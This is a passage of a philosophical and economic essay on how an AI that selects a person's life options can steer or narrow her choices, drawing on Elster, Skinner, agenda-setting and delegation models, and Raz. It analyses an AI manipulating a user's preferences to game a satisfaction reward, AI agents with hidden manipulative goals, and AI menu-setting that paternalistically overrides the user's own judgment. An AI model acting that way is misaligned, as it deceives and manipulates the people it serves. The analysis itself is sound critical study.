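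Elster replies that the benefit to rulers could explain their subjects' contentment only if the rulers produced that contentment intentionally, or if some mechanism leads from the benefit back to the contentment. He doubts the first because he thinks many states of mind arise only as by-products of doing something else. A person can't make herself spontaneous by trying to be, and she usually fails to impress people if they see that she is trying. Elster draws on the historian Paul Veyne, who studied the games and public buildings that rich Greeks and Romans paid for. Veyne argues that the rich did not provide these as a scheme to keep the poor docile, and that poor people resigned themselves to their position without anybody arranging it.

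Elster's argument is persuasive about ancient notables, who had few ways to find out what their subjects felt and fewer to adjust a display to each of them. It is less persuasive as a general rule, since parents often shape their children's wants deliberately, with uneven success, and Johansson's experimenters knew what effect they were looking for. His point about mechanisms is more useful for thinking about AI, because it shows what a designer would need. A system that tries something, measures how satisfied people are, and repeats whatever worked has the missing link between the benefit and its cause, even if nobody knows how to implant a want or intends to.

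The psychologist B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two* (1948) describes a community designed by its founder, Frazier. He has the children trained by rewarding the behaviour he wants, and changes the training when experiments show a better way. The adults work a few hours a day, enjoy music and friendship, and do whatever they want. Nobody punishes them. Frazier says openly that the community controls people more thoroughly than governments do, and he thinks they feel free because it shapes what they want.

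The philosopher Robert Kane uses *Walden Two* to argue that people can want a deeper kind of freedom than this. The inhabitants can have and do whatever they choose, but only because others have trained them since childhood to choose what they can have. Kane calls this covert non-constraining control. People under constraining control know that their wills are being frustrated, while the inhabitants of *Walden Two* are never frustrated because someone else shaped their wills. Kane thinks they lack free will, by which he means the power to be the ultimate source of one's own purposes. Skinner would reply that nobody has that power. If other people and accidents shape everyone's wants anyway, it seems better for someone careful to shape them than to leave the job to advertisers.

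Someone who agrees with Skinner about the ultimate sources of our wants can still object to Frazier. He is an identifiable person who shaped the residents' wants and could have made them want something else, and they can't easily examine his methods or replace him. That objection doesn't depend on Kane's theory of free will. Frazier also went further than Mara's AI. He changed the residents' wants themselves, while the AI, as far as we know, changed what she could have and left her wants to adjust. But an AI that learns what she wants from her responses may also end up changing her wants, without anyone planning it.

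### Learning what someone wants from a menu

Suppose only three lives are at issue: the ship, the school and the orchard. The AI has removed the ship. It learns what Mara wants from her choices, and she chooses the school over the orchard. That choice fits three rankings, since the ship could come first, second or last.

| Mara's ranking, best first | Chooses from school and orchard | Would choose if the ship were available |
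|---|---|---|
| Ship, school, orchard | School | Ship |
| School, ship, orchard | School | School |
| School, orchard, ship | School | School |

An AI that never offers Mara the ship can't tell whether she still longs for the sea, always liked the school best, or once preferred the ship and adapted. Offering it would show whether she still longs for the sea, but it wouldn't distinguish the other two cases, because her ranking is now the same in both. To distinguish them, the AI would need a record of what she wanted before the ship was removed as an option, which Elster's reversal test also requires.

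The AI may still become more confident that Mara prefers the school to the ship, although she never had the chance to choose the ship. If it began by treating all six possible rankings of the school, the orchard and the ship as equally likely, the school beat the ship in three of them. After Mara chooses the school over the orchard, three rankings remain, and the school beats the ship in two, so the AI's estimate rises from 50% to 67%. This inference is valid but easy to misuse. If the AI had picked the 12 lives at random from the 400, the same counting would give a 12 in 13 chance that Mara prefers the life she chose to any particular life the AI removed, but only a 12 in 400 chance that it is her favourite of them all. The AI could therefore be right that she prefers her choice to nearly any given removed life, and still almost certainly be wrong to conclude that she prefers it to every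 one of them.

This problem gets worse over time. Suppose Mara rates her life 6 out of 10 in her first year at the school and 9 in her fifth, by which time she has stopped thinking about the sea. The AI records an improvement. Her life may have improved, if she has discovered how good teaching is, but her ratings would also have risen if she had merely given up on sailing. If the AI uses her ratings to design other people's menus, it will count removing ships as a success.

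More data of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, mention a formal proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that one can't infer both what a person wants and how rational she is from her behaviour alone. One also has to assume something about what people ought to want or how they reason. This affects recommender systems, which decide what many websites show their users and learn mostly from clicks. According to Franklin and colleagues, companies have largely stopped relying on users' own ratings because these predict behaviour less well.

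### Rewarding satisfaction

So far the AI has only misunderstood Mara. If its designers also reward it for her satisfaction, it can score higher by changing what she wants. Suppose she still longs for the ship, and the AI's score is her satisfaction out of 10 minus a penalty for whatever it does. These numbers are invented too.

- It can leave her at the school, where her satisfaction is 6. The score is 6.
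- It can give the ship back. Her satisfaction rises to 9, but storms and long absences from her friends cost 4. The score is 5.
- It can spend a year showing her the worst of life at sea, until she no longer wants it. She then rates the school at 9, and the effort costs 1. The score is 8.

Changing her wants gets the higher score, and it would do so more often the more expensive or dangerous people's wants were. The score doesn't distinguish a satisfied want from one that has gone away. Training that reinforces whatever scores well is enough to produce this behavior, even if the AI isn't malicious and doesn't represent what it is doing as manipulation. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) describes the general problem of how a system can become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to induce, intensify or narrow. Franklin and colleagues describe a simpler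 version in recommender systems, where what a person watches changes what she likes, which changes what the system shows her next.

Scoring the AI by what Mara wanted at the start would stop it from talking her out of sailing, but it would also count as a failure if she tried teaching and genuinely came to love it. Franklin and colleagues suggest paying attention to people's preferences about how their preferences change. Someone may be happy for a friend's enthusiasm or a month's trial to change her mind but object to subliminal messages of the kind Colburn condemns. Mara could tell the AI that it may show her both the good and the bad sides of sailing but not a year of shipwrecks. This seems right, though the AI could in time shape those preferences too, so it would help to state them early.

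Kanwal and Tran want designers to stop treating preferences as a fixed target and to govern how AI systems influence them over time. They distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of a person's identity, and broad values. This distinction helps explain why clicks mislead, since clicks mostly reveal short-term wants. They propose that people's values should develop in ways that are coherent, well informed, endorsed on reflection and protected from manipulation. But somebody has to decide what counts as coherent or well informed, and a designer who steers people's values within approved limits is doing a milder version of Frazier's job. Reflective endorsement is the best safeguard on their list, but people sometimes endorse a change only because it has already happened, as in Pettigrew's example of the reluctant parent.

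### Experiments with AI assistants

Some experiments test what happens when an AI narrows people's options. In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) had 274 people supervise simulated delivery drones. Each person watched ten videos of a drone getting into difficulty and, after each one, had seven seconds to choose what the drone should do. Everyone saw six actions. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left six, four, two or one of them selectable and greyed out the rest. In the first nine videos, the action that would save the drone was always selectable.

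People with only one selectable action felt less autonomous than people with two, four or six, and the gap grew over the session. They also tended to find the task less meaningful, though they saved more drones because the AI had left them only the right action. The researchers found no comparable gap among the other groups. People with two actions felt about as free as people with six, even though they could see the other four greyed out on the screen. This suggests that people notice when they have no choice but are not very sensitive to how much choice they have. If so, Mara would hardly feel the difference between 12 lives and 400, especially if the AI never showed her the others. But the drone task lasted well under an hour and didn't affect anyone's future.

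Among people who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous made better decisions. Feeling autonomous may have helped them, but understanding the task better may also have made people feel more in charge. Faas and colleagues also describe an earlier study of loan officers whose job had become entering data for an AI and passing on its decisions. Some began manipulating the data to get the decisions they wanted. They had apparently not adapted to the restriction, perhaps because they could still get around it.

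Other experiments keep the options the same and change how people see them. Sahand Sabour and colleagues, in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), had 233 people rate their options in a financial or emotional decision before and after talking with an AI agent. Neutral agents were meant to help, while manipulative agents had hidden instructions to push people towards a harmful option. In financial decisions, about 62% of people who spoke to a manipulative agent moved towards the harmful option, compared with 36% of those who spoke to a neutral one. In emotional decisions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agents that also had explicit instructions on psychological tactics did no better than those with only the hidden goal, so the designers didn't need to specify tactics to change people's ratings.

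An assistant can also narrow what people do without anyone intending it. In an experiment with 118 Indians and Americans, Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha (2025) found that an AI's writing suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles, even though participants could reject any suggestion and write whatever they liked.

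## How far the person who sets the options can fix the result

An AI that knows what Mara wants can steer her toward a particular kind of life without changing her wants, by choosing her options so that she likes that life best. Economists have studied this kind of influence since the 1970s, mostly with voters, taxpayers and managers in mind. Three of their models show how a person can choose freely while somebody else largely decides what she ends up with.

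### Take it or leave it

In many American school districts, officials propose a budget and residents vote yes or no. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) assumes that the officials know what voters want and would like to spend as much as possible. If the proposal fails, the law sets a fallback, such as last year's spending or nothing. Voters who want a smaller budget can't hold out for one, because only the officials can make proposals.

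The same thing can happen to a single person, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the lives open to Mara differ only in safety, from 0 for the most dangerous to 100 for the safest. She would most like 60, and dislikes being above it as much as being below it. The AI cares more about her safety than she does and wants 95 for her. It offers her one life, and if she refuses she carries on as she is, at 30. That is 30 points below her ideal, so she will accept anything up to 30 points above it. The AI offers 90, and she takes it. (Like Romer and Rosenthal, we can assume that she says yes when she doesn't mind either way.)

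| Refusal outcome | Safest life Mara will accept | What the AI offers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 95 |
| 30 | 90 | 90 |
| 55 | 65 | 65 |

When her refusal outcome is between 25 and 60, each one-point improvement in it makes the result one point worse for the AI. At 25 or below, the AI gets exactly the result it prefers.

Suppose her refusal outcome is 30 and the AI adds ten lives to the menu, at safety levels from 91 to 100. She now has eleven lives to choose from, but she still takes the one at 90. Raising her refusal outcome to 55 would bring her 25 points closer to her ideal without adding any lives. An extra life at 60 would help her even more, but the AI decides which lives to add. So the refusal outcome is a better guide to her influence than the number of options.

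Romer and Rosenthal conclude that voters may be better off if officials can raise some tax money without their approval. If every tax needs approval, a "no" vote leaves the service with nothing, and officials can use that prospect to get a large budget through. Similarly, the worse an old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement a highway department can get voters to approve. Yet by ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, if a new bridge is worth building at all, its best size doesn't depend on the state of the old one.

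Before 1987, the fallback in Oregon's school budget elections was often zero or close to it. From 1987 to 1990, a district whose voters rejected the budget could still spend at least as much as the year before, without adjustment for inflation. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that this change sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

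The officials in Romer and Rosenthal's model can't change the fallback. Mara is in a weaker position if the AI also decides what happens when she refuses, because it can then make refusing worse, as Enoch's robber does. If her refusal outcome is 25 or lower, the AI gets 95 every time.

Having a good fallback if they refuse protects a person choosing alone better than it protects a group that votes. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a legislature in which one person repeatedly proposes alternatives to whatever the previous votes left in place. Under a condition that holds for many kinds of policy, this person gets their favourite outcome whatever the original fallback was, even though the voters think ahead. A person choosing alone can refuse any step that makes them worse off, but a majority can pass a step that makes other people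 worse off. So if a whole population votes on the menus that an AI proposes, a good fallback at the start may not be enough.

Mara also does better if the AI is unsure what she wants. Suppose her refusal outcome is 30 and the AI thinks her ideal is equally likely to be 60 or 40. If it offers only 90, she accepts if her ideal is 60, but refuses and stays at 30 if it is 40. If it offers both 50 and 70, she takes 70 if her ideal is 60 and 50 if it is 40 (again settling ties in the AI's favour). The average outcome is 60 with either menu, but a risk-averse AI will prefer to offer the two lives. Mara's ideal is in fact 60, so she gets 70 instead of 90.

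*Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) shows that, under reasonable conditions, a proposer who doesn't know the chooser's ideal outcome does best by letting her pick anything between the refusal outcome and the proposer's own favourite. She then often gets exactly what she wants. If the proposer knew her ideal, the chooser would lose this advantage, and the situation would be the one Romer and Rosenthal described.

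### The planner who knows everyone

The economist Partha Dasgupta, writing in the same 1982 collection as Elster, describes a government that knows everybody's preferences and possessions and works out the best distribution of goods by its own standard of social welfare. It could order each person to take their share. But a theorem of welfare economics implies that, if preferences meet certain technical conditions, the government can get the same result by announcing a price for every good, adjusting each person's income with taxes and subsidies, and letting everyone buy what they like.

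Suppose Mara always spends 60% of her income on food and 40% on books, and the government wants her to have 30 units of food and 10 books. It sets the price of food at 2 and the price of a book at 4, and ensures her income is 100. She could buy 50 units of food and no books, or 10 units of food and 20 books, but she spends 60 on food and 40 on books, which gets her 30 units and 10 books. With an income of 50, she would have bought 15 units and 5 books just as freely.

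Dasgupta notes that the price system needs far fewer messages than a system of orders. With 1,000 people and 50 goods, the government announces 1,000 incomes and 50 prices instead of issuing 50,000 instructions. He asks whether there would be much to choose between the two systems if sending messages used no resources. One objection is that freedom under the price system is an illusion, because the government knows what each person will buy and has set prices and incomes to bring it about. Dasgupta replies that a person could still have chosen otherwise even if the government knew what she would choose, and that being aware of the government's knowledge gives her no good reason to think she isn't choosing.

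Predicting what someone will choose doesn't remove any of her options. A friend who knows that Mara will order tea doesn't take coffee off the menu. But the government uses its forecast to decide which budget to give Mara, so what she buys depends on what it wants her to buy. Her purchases would not depend on the wishes of a forecaster who knew her habits just as well but had no control over prices or incomes. Although Mara can buy 20 books, the government decides that she will buy 10, and she can prevent this only by buying things she likes less.

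When everyone faces the same prices, people trade until no further trade would benefit both sides. The government therefore can't use prices to produce a distribution that leaves such trades unmade, though it could order one. If it cares about a person's welfare, her preferences also affect the share it plans for her, but they would affect it just as much if the government issued orders. Her act of choosing therefore adds nothing to the influence of her preferences.

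This scheme doesn't require secrecy or a change in anyone's wants, so the objections to magicians' tricks and to Skinner's *Walden Two* don't apply to it. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions, which depends on who has the information. Mara has formal authority over her shopping, but the government has most of the real authority.

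Dasgupta doesn't think actual governments know this much, and he bases his case for individual choice on what they don't know. In one of his examples, people differ in how much they can produce in an hour. A government that could observe these abilities and wanted the greatest total welfare would, under fairly mild assumptions, have the most able people work so much that they ended up worse off than everyone else. If it had to ask people how able they were, the most able would therefore have a reason to lie. When it can observe only incomes, the best it can do is to tax income and let people decide how long to work, which produces more welfare than any system of orders would.

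### What only the chooser knows

In Dasgupta's tax example, people would use their private knowledge to avoid what the government has planned for them. But the person who sets the options may also need the chooser's knowledge. A company may want a manager to decide on spending because the manager knows what a project needs, but managers tend to spend too much. The company can limit the manager's options without making the decision itself. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) traces the standard model of this situation to the economist Bengt Holmström's 1977 work.

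Let *t* be the amount of adventure, from 0 to 1, that would be best for Mara by the AI's standards. She knows *t*, perhaps because only she knows how she copes with loneliness and bad weather. The AI knows only that every value is equally likely. Mara always wants a little more adventure than *t*, so if she is free to choose, she picks *t* + *b*. Suppose that *b* is 0.1 and that the AI's loss is the square of the distance between her choice and *t*.

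If she chooses without restriction, her choice is always 0.1 too high, so the loss is 0.1², or 0.0100. If the AI gives her a single option, its best guess is 0.5, and the average loss is 1/12, or 0.0833. That is more than eight times the loss from letting her choose, because her knowledge reduces the loss by much more than her small bias increases it.

The AI can do slightly better by capping the amount of adventure she may choose at some level *c*. The cap matters only when she wants more than *c*, which happens when *t* is above *c* − *b*, and she then chooses *c* itself. The AI should therefore set *c* to the single level that suits it best across all those cases, which is the average value of *t* among them. These values are spread evenly from *c* − *b* to 1, so their average is (*c* − *b* + 1)/2. Setting this equal to *c* gives *c* = 1 − *b*, or 0.9 in this example.

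With this cap, Mara chooses as she likes when *t* is below 0.8, and the AI's loss is 0.0100 as before. In the remaining fifth of cases, where *t* is between 0.8 and 1, she picks 0.9 and the loss averages 0.0033. The overall average loss is 0.8 × 0.0100 + 0.2 × 0.0033, or about 0.0087. Holmström proved that no other menu does better in this setting. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows that an unbroken range of options is also best in other settings if the two parties' preferences are similar enough.

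The cap leaves Mara a good deal of influence, since the result follows what she knows in most cases. But a menu can give the AI everything it wants even when it doesn't know the crucial fact. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example in which the chooser's ideal is either 0.5 or 1, and the designer wants 0.1 less than the ideal but can't tell which it is. The designer offers only 0.4 and 0.9. A chooser whose ideal is 0.5 picks 0.4, which is nearer than 0.9, and one whose ideal is 1 picks 0.9, so the designer's loss is zero. With the best cap, 0.9, the first chooser would take 0.5, and the designer's average loss would be 0.005. If Mara were in this position, the AI would learn something from her choice and still get exactly the result it wanted.

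### What happens as the menu-setter learns

If the AI has to pick one option for Mara, its best choice is the average of the values that *t* might have. Its expected loss is then the variance of *t*, which measures how far *t* tends to be from that average. If she chooses without restriction, the AI's loss is *b*². So the AI does better by choosing for her than by leaving her choice unrestricted when the variance is less than *b*².

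Suppose *b* is still 0.1 and the AI gradually narrows the range in which *t* could lie, with every value in the range still equally likely.

| Width of the range for *t* | Loss with unrestricted choice | Loss with the best menu | Loss with one dictated option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 | 0.0833 |
| 0.3 | 0.0100 | 0.0056 | 0.0075 |
| 0.2 | 0.0100 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |

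Dictating is better than unrestricted choice once the range is narrower than about 0.35. A menu with a cap is still better than both until the range shrinks to 0.2, which is twice *b*. At that point the cap is so low that she would choose it whatever *t* was, so the best menu contains only one option. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (Kleiner 2022) makes the equivalent point for a range of width 1, where separate decisions leave no choice once the bias reaches one half.

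Kleiner also shows that linking two decisions can preserve some choice when the bias is this large. If the bias is two thirds in each decision, the best rule fixes the total and lets the chooser divide it. For example, the AI might set how much adventure Mara has at work and on holiday combined, and let her decide how to split it. But this helps the AI only because it doesn't know which split would suit her, and once it knows, it can set the split too.

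Other reasons to give people options also weaken as the designer learns more. Ball and Gao consider a chooser who doesn't know *t* but can learn it with effort. Someone with no influence over the result has little reason to make that effort, so the designer may offer more options to encourage it. The designer may also remove the options around the one the chooser would pick without investigating. Alonso, Gan and Hu (2026), in *Robust Delegation*, find that uncertainty about what choosers want can also justify giving them more discretion. Neither reason applies to an AI that already knows the facts and what Mara wants.

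The economist Friedrich Hayek came to a similar conclusion without a model. In FEE's *The Case for Freedom* (1960), he says that if some people were omniscient and knew everyone's future wants, "there would be little case for liberty". He thinks liberty makes such complete foresight impossible. That may be true of a whole society, but the AI in the example needs much less than omniscience to prefer dictating to Mara. It only has to narrow *t* to a fifth of its original range.

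A benevolent AI could still disagree with Mara, just as the son who takes away his father's dessert is benevolent but disagrees with what his father would do at the table. If the AI did agree with her, *b* would be zero, and dictating would never beat letting her choose. But the advantage of letting her choose would shrink along with the AI's uncertainty about *t*, and an AI that knew *t* exactly would have no reason of this kind to prefer either. The model doesn't determine whose ideal is right. Ball and Gao treat the designer's ideal as correct and the chooser's as biased, while Jia starts from the chooser's ideal and puts the designer's below it. The calculations are the same because they depend only on the gap between the two ideals.

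A better reason for caution is that the AI can be wrong about how much it knows. The variance that matters is how far *t* actually tends to be from the AI's estimate, not how far the AI believes it to be. An AI that has never offered Mara the ship may be too sure that she wouldn't want it. If it stops giving her choices, it also loses one way of finding out that she has changed. So a menu-setter has good reason to keep offering real alternatives, including some it expects her to reject. But this reason depends on the AI's ignorance, so it gets weaker if the AI can learn the same things by talking to her.

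### Reasons that don't depend on ignorance

An AI that knows Mara well enough therefore has no reason of this kind to leave her a choice, and any remaining reason must come from the value of choosing itself. A post on Econlib (2017) argues, against Hayek, that the case for freedom would still be strong even if everyone knew all their future wants and exactly how they would use their freedom.

Walker (2020), in *Value of choice*, considers a patient who believes that her doctor has her interests at heart and is the better judge of which treatment will work. If choosing matters to her only because it gets her the right treatment, she should let the doctor decide. She may also value choosing because it lets her shape her own life, but that hardly explains why she would care about choosing between two very similar antibiotics. Yet patients may want even that choice, including those who intend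 to leave it to the doctor. Walker explains this with what the philosopher T. M. Scanlon calls the symbolic value of choice (Scanlon 1986, *The Significance of Choice*). Roughly, the idea is that when people normally decide something for themselves, not letting someone decide it can imply that she isn't competent to.

This gives the AI a reason to offer Mara a choice no matter how well it knows her. But it may not be a reason to give her any influence over the result. If all that matters is that nobody treats her as incompetent, it might seem enough to offer her a menu from which she is certain to pick the life the AI wants. She could well feel differently if she learned that the AI had selected the other 11 lives because it knew she would reject them.

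## How many options, and which ones, a free choice needs

One AI offers Mara 12 lives, of which she is sure to take one and reject the rest, while another offers her 12 lives she finds hard to choose between. Most people would say the second menu gives her more freedom, but it is surprisingly hard to find a measure of freedom that ranks it higher.

### Counting

The economists Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, tried to rank option sets by how much freedom of choice they offer, whatever the chooser happens to like. They required the ranking to be consistent, so that if one set offers at least as much freedom as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, the first offers at least as much as the third. They also made three assumptions:

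1. All sets with a single option offer equal freedom. Someone who can only go to sea has no choice, and neither has someone who can only teach.
2. Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they compare.

Each of these looks harmless, but together they imply that only the number of options matters.

The first step is to show that sets of the same size are always equal. Removing the school from {ship, school} and {school, orchard} leaves two single options, which are equal by the first assumption. Adding the school back to both keeps them equal by the third. So any two pairs that share an option are equal. The pairs {ship, school} and {orchard, monastery} share nothing, but {school, orchard} shares an option with each of them. It is therefore equal to both, so they are equal to each other.

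The same argument works for sets of three. If two such sets share an option, removing it leaves two pairs, which we already know are equal, and putting it back keeps them equal. If they share nothing, we can swap one member of the first for one member of the second. The new set overlaps with both originals, so it is equal to each of them, and they are equal to each other. Sets of four follow from sets of three, and so on.

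The second step is to show that larger sets offer more freedom. By the second assumption, {ship, school} offers more freedom than {ship}. Adding the orchard to both sets preserves the ranking, so {ship, school, orchard} offers more than {ship, orchard}. Adding further options to both sets in this way shows that one extra option increases the freedom any set offers. If we drop one life from any set of 13, the remaining 12 offer as much freedom as any other 12, so the full 13 offer more. The larger set therefore always offers more freedom, whatever options it contains.

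By this rule, Mara has less freedom with 12 lives than with 400, which sounds right. But the rule also implies that any 12 lives give her exactly as much freedom as any other 12, which sounds wrong. In the standard counterexample, a traveller who can go only by train has as much freedom as one who can go only in a blue car. If we add a red car to each traveller's options, the third assumption implies that their freedom is still equal. Yet the first traveller can now choose between rail and road, while the second can choose only the colour of the car. The third assumption goes wrong because a new option may add a lot to one set and almost nothing to another that already contains something like it.

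An AI could score highly under the counting rule by giving Mara 400 nearly identical village schools, or by redescribing the options. "Going to sea" is one way of life, or forty if each kind of ship counts separately. *Freedom* (Ryan 2012), a set of lecture slides on these rankings, takes the complete list of options as given, as such theories generally do. But somebody had to decide what counts as a separate way of life before anyone could say that the AI removed 388 of them.

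### Variety and quality

Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of Choice*, compares the counting rule with one based on the range that a set covers. Suppose again that lives differ only in how safe they are, from 0 to 100, and that the range is the distance between the safest and the most dangerous. Ten lives scored from 91 to 100 cover a range of 9, while two lives scored 20 and 80 cover a range of 60. The range rule therefore says that the two lives offer more freedom, which seems more sensible than the counting rule's ranking. But adding a life at 50 to those two would not increase the range, even though it might suit many people best. Klemisch-Ahlert therefore also looks for ways to resolve conflicts between number and range.

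Lives differ in many ways, and somebody has to decide which differences matter. Twelve jobs in twelve climates vary a great deal, but they would be a poor selection for someone whose main question is whether to live a religious life.

Variety also ignores how good the options are. Sen objected that the counting rule gives someone choosing among three things she finds bad, awful and gruesome as much freedom as someone choosing among three things she finds wonderful. One response is to rank each set by its best option for the person. This measure may seem natural for an AI that aims at Mara's good, but it implies that the AI could remove 399 lives without reducing her freedom, as long as it kept the best one. Peter Jones and Robert Sugden instead count only the options that a reasonable person might choose. This excludes the gruesome options, but it may not exclude the 11 lives that Mara is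 sure to reject, because other reasonable people might love them.

Wall proposes that the quality of an option set depends on how well it serves the person's own outlook, now and in the near future, and on how good the options really are. Excellent options that don't interest her won't help her live on her own terms. By the first standard, a menu with one life that appeals to Mara and 11 that don't is hardly better than a menu with only the life that appeals to her.

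Wall also denies that having more options is always better, even when the options are varied. One reason is that people sometimes need to be able to close options off. If Mara always had to have as many options as possible, she could never marry or make any other binding commitment. So a theory of free choice can't simply require the AI to offer her as many options as it can.

### What an untaken option can do

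Sen's contrast between fasting and starving also shows why the best option isn't all that matters. Suppose somebody takes away all the food that a man fasting for religious reasons could have eaten. He still eats nothing, but he is no longer fasting, because to fast is to go without food one could have. Losing an option he was never going to take has changed what he is doing.

Something similar may be true of Mara. If she could have gone to sea, by teaching she is also staying, and she may see that as something she does for her pupils. If the AI has removed that option, she teaches the same lessons but has given up nothing for her pupils. Wall borrows a related idea from the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who observes that a person who chooses between options brings about one thing and prevents others. Such a person decides what she doesn't do as well as what she does, so more of her life is her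 own doing.

This argument covers fewer options than it first appears to. A person doesn't fast by leaving out a dish she has never heard of, and if Mara has never thought about lighthouse keeping, losing that option doesn't make teaching a different activity. An option matters in this way only if the person has some reason to want it, or at least if there is some point in refusing it. Most of the 388 probably don't meet that condition for her. Some very bad options do, because nobody can be faithful if infidelity is impossible, or honest if she can't lie.

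In *Human Rights and Capabilities* (2005), Sen uses another example to separate two aspects of freedom, opportunity and process. Natasha would like to go out one evening. If the authorities order her to stay in, she loses an opportunity. If they order her to go out, she does what she would have done anyway, but they have still violated her freedom by forcing the action on her, which is a fault in the process. Sen adds that her opportunities may have shrunk too, since a plausible account of opportunity can include having alternatives. If the menu held only Mara's favourite life, she would be in the same position as Natasha when ordered to go out. With 12 lives on the menu, nobody has ordered Mara into any one of them, so whatever is wrong is less obvious.

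### The pit and the island

Joseph Raz, a legal and political philosopher, argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an autonomous life has three conditions: the mental abilities to form plans and carry them out, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation by other people.

Raz uses two imaginary people to explain the second condition. The Man in the Pit, whose case Wall borrows, will spend the rest of his life in the hole he fell into. He has enough food and is not in pain, but he can hardly move. He can decide whether to eat or sleep now or later, and whether to scratch his ear. The Hounded Woman lives on a small desert island with a fierce animal that is always hunting her. Staying alive takes all her strength and ingenuity, and she never has a chance to think about anything else.

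The Man in the Pit makes plenty of choices, but none of them matters, while the Hounded Woman's choices all matter so much that she must always choose whatever keeps her alive. Raz concludes that an adequate range must include both important long-term options and small everyday ones, with a fair spread in between. The options must also be varied. Raz says a choice among hundreds of identical houses is no choice compared with one between a town flat and a suburban house. The counting rule could easily rank the Man in the Pit above Mara, because he has far more than 12 moments at which he could scratch his ear.

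Raz gives a rough test for whether a person has an adequate range of options. He holds that people have innate drives to move about, exercise their bodies, stimulate their senses, use their imagination and affection, and occupy their minds. An autonomous person must have options that let her use all these capacities throughout her life, and she must also be able to decline to develop any of them.

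Twelve varied lives could easily pass this test. The village school would exercise most of Mara's capacities, and she would still make thousands of smaller decisions there. But Wall finds the test too easy to pass. The Old Order Amish, a religious community that keeps apart from modern life, give their members chances to move, feel, imagine and think, yet Wall thinks the community doesn't support autonomy. The test also concerns the drives everyone shares, and two people with the same drives may need different options.

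Wall's last objection is that an adequate range of options may not be the best one. Suppose Henry has an adequate range and we could give him one more option that would interest him without leading him astray. If we care about his autonomy, we have a reason to give it to him even though he already has enough. We may have stronger reasons not to, such as the burden on other people. Similarly, even if 12 lives are enough for Mara, the AI needs a reason to withhold a thirteenth.

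Another approach lists the areas of life in which people most need choices. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whom Wall quotes, mentions political activity, intimate relationships, public expression, associates, self-governing groups and occupation. By this standard, Mara doesn't have enough options if the 12 lives offer 12 occupations but only one political outlook. Wall thinks such lists miss what he calls vital options, which a particular person must have to continue the life she has chosen. A man who has built his life around a family farm may lose his autonomy when the farm fails, even if plenty of other jobs are available. Raz likewise holds that the longer someone has been committed to a project, the less able she is to replace it with another.

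So the timing of the AI's selection matters. If Mara had already spent five years learning to sail, the ship would be a vital option, and no number of schools could make up for losing it. If the AI made its selection before she had begun anything, she had no vital options to lose. It also matters whether the 12 lives stay open. Wall thinks autonomy is an ongoing way of living, so choosing a life freely at the start is not enough. If Mara can move from the school to the orchard at forty, her 12 options are worth much more than if the other 11 disappear once she chooses one.

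Mara meets the first condition, since she reasons well. Independence is harder to judge. The AI has not threatened her or, as far as anyone knows, manipulated her. But *The Morality of Freedom* treats coercion and manipulation as wrong because they subject one person's will to another's, and *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* presents this account as deeply relational, meaning that a person's autonomy depends on her relations with other people as well as on what she can do. On that reading, a range of options, however varied, might still be inadequate because of who supplied it.

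### Whether losing bad options is a loss

Raz also provides the best argument for a benevolent menu. He holds that autonomy "is valuable only if exercised in pursuit of the good". Choosing freely doesn't make a worthless activity worthwhile or a cruel one any better. So the ideal of autonomy requires only that morally acceptable options be available. Penner concludes in *Taking Raz Seriously* that the state does not reduce the value of personal autonomy when it removes some bad options without infringing basic liberties.

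One of Raz's examples makes this persuasive. A man is offered a career as an electrician, and he may refuse it only if he kills someone. If he refuses, he is offered dentistry on the same terms, and so on through every other career. He has many options, but if he is a decent man he will be an electrician. The options that require murder do not give him a choice of career. If all 388 lives that the AI removed were like those options, it took nothing of value from Mara.

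Raz responds to the objection that people can be virtuous only if they have chances to do wrong. He argues that any life that could have moral merit already contains opportunities for dishonesty, cruelty, laziness and pettiness, so nobody has to preserve further chances to do wrong. This also answers much of the worry about honesty and faithfulness, since each of the 12 lives will include people Mara could lie to or let down.

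Raz's critics mostly accept that choosing a bad option has little value, but they doubt that having one has none. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* concludes that both of his claims are too strong. Wall agrees with Raz that there is no value in splitting pebbles on a beach, but thinks being able to do it might still benefit someone. If all her other options are good, deliberately passing over a worthless one may make her more autonomous. However, the benefit must be small, and it shrinks as worthless options multiply.

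Wall's stronger example is the philosopher Bernard Williams's version of the life of the painter Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in Polynesia. Leaving them is wrong, and he could never justify it to them, but the painting is worthwhile and he has already given much of his life to it. Wall thinks that Gauguin has an interest in being able to go, and that going may be a valuable use of his autonomy, but that he has no *claim* to go because nobody has a claim to treat other people wrongly. People can pursue good things in bad ways, so sorting options into good and bad may remove some that a person needs.

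Waldron argues in *A Right to Do Wrong* that rights protect choices in important areas such as politics, religion and marriage, where people can go most seriously wrong. If rights covered only choices that are morally beyond criticism, they would mostly protect trivial ones. An AI that removed every mistaken political or religious life from Mara's options might leave her free to choose only in less important matters.

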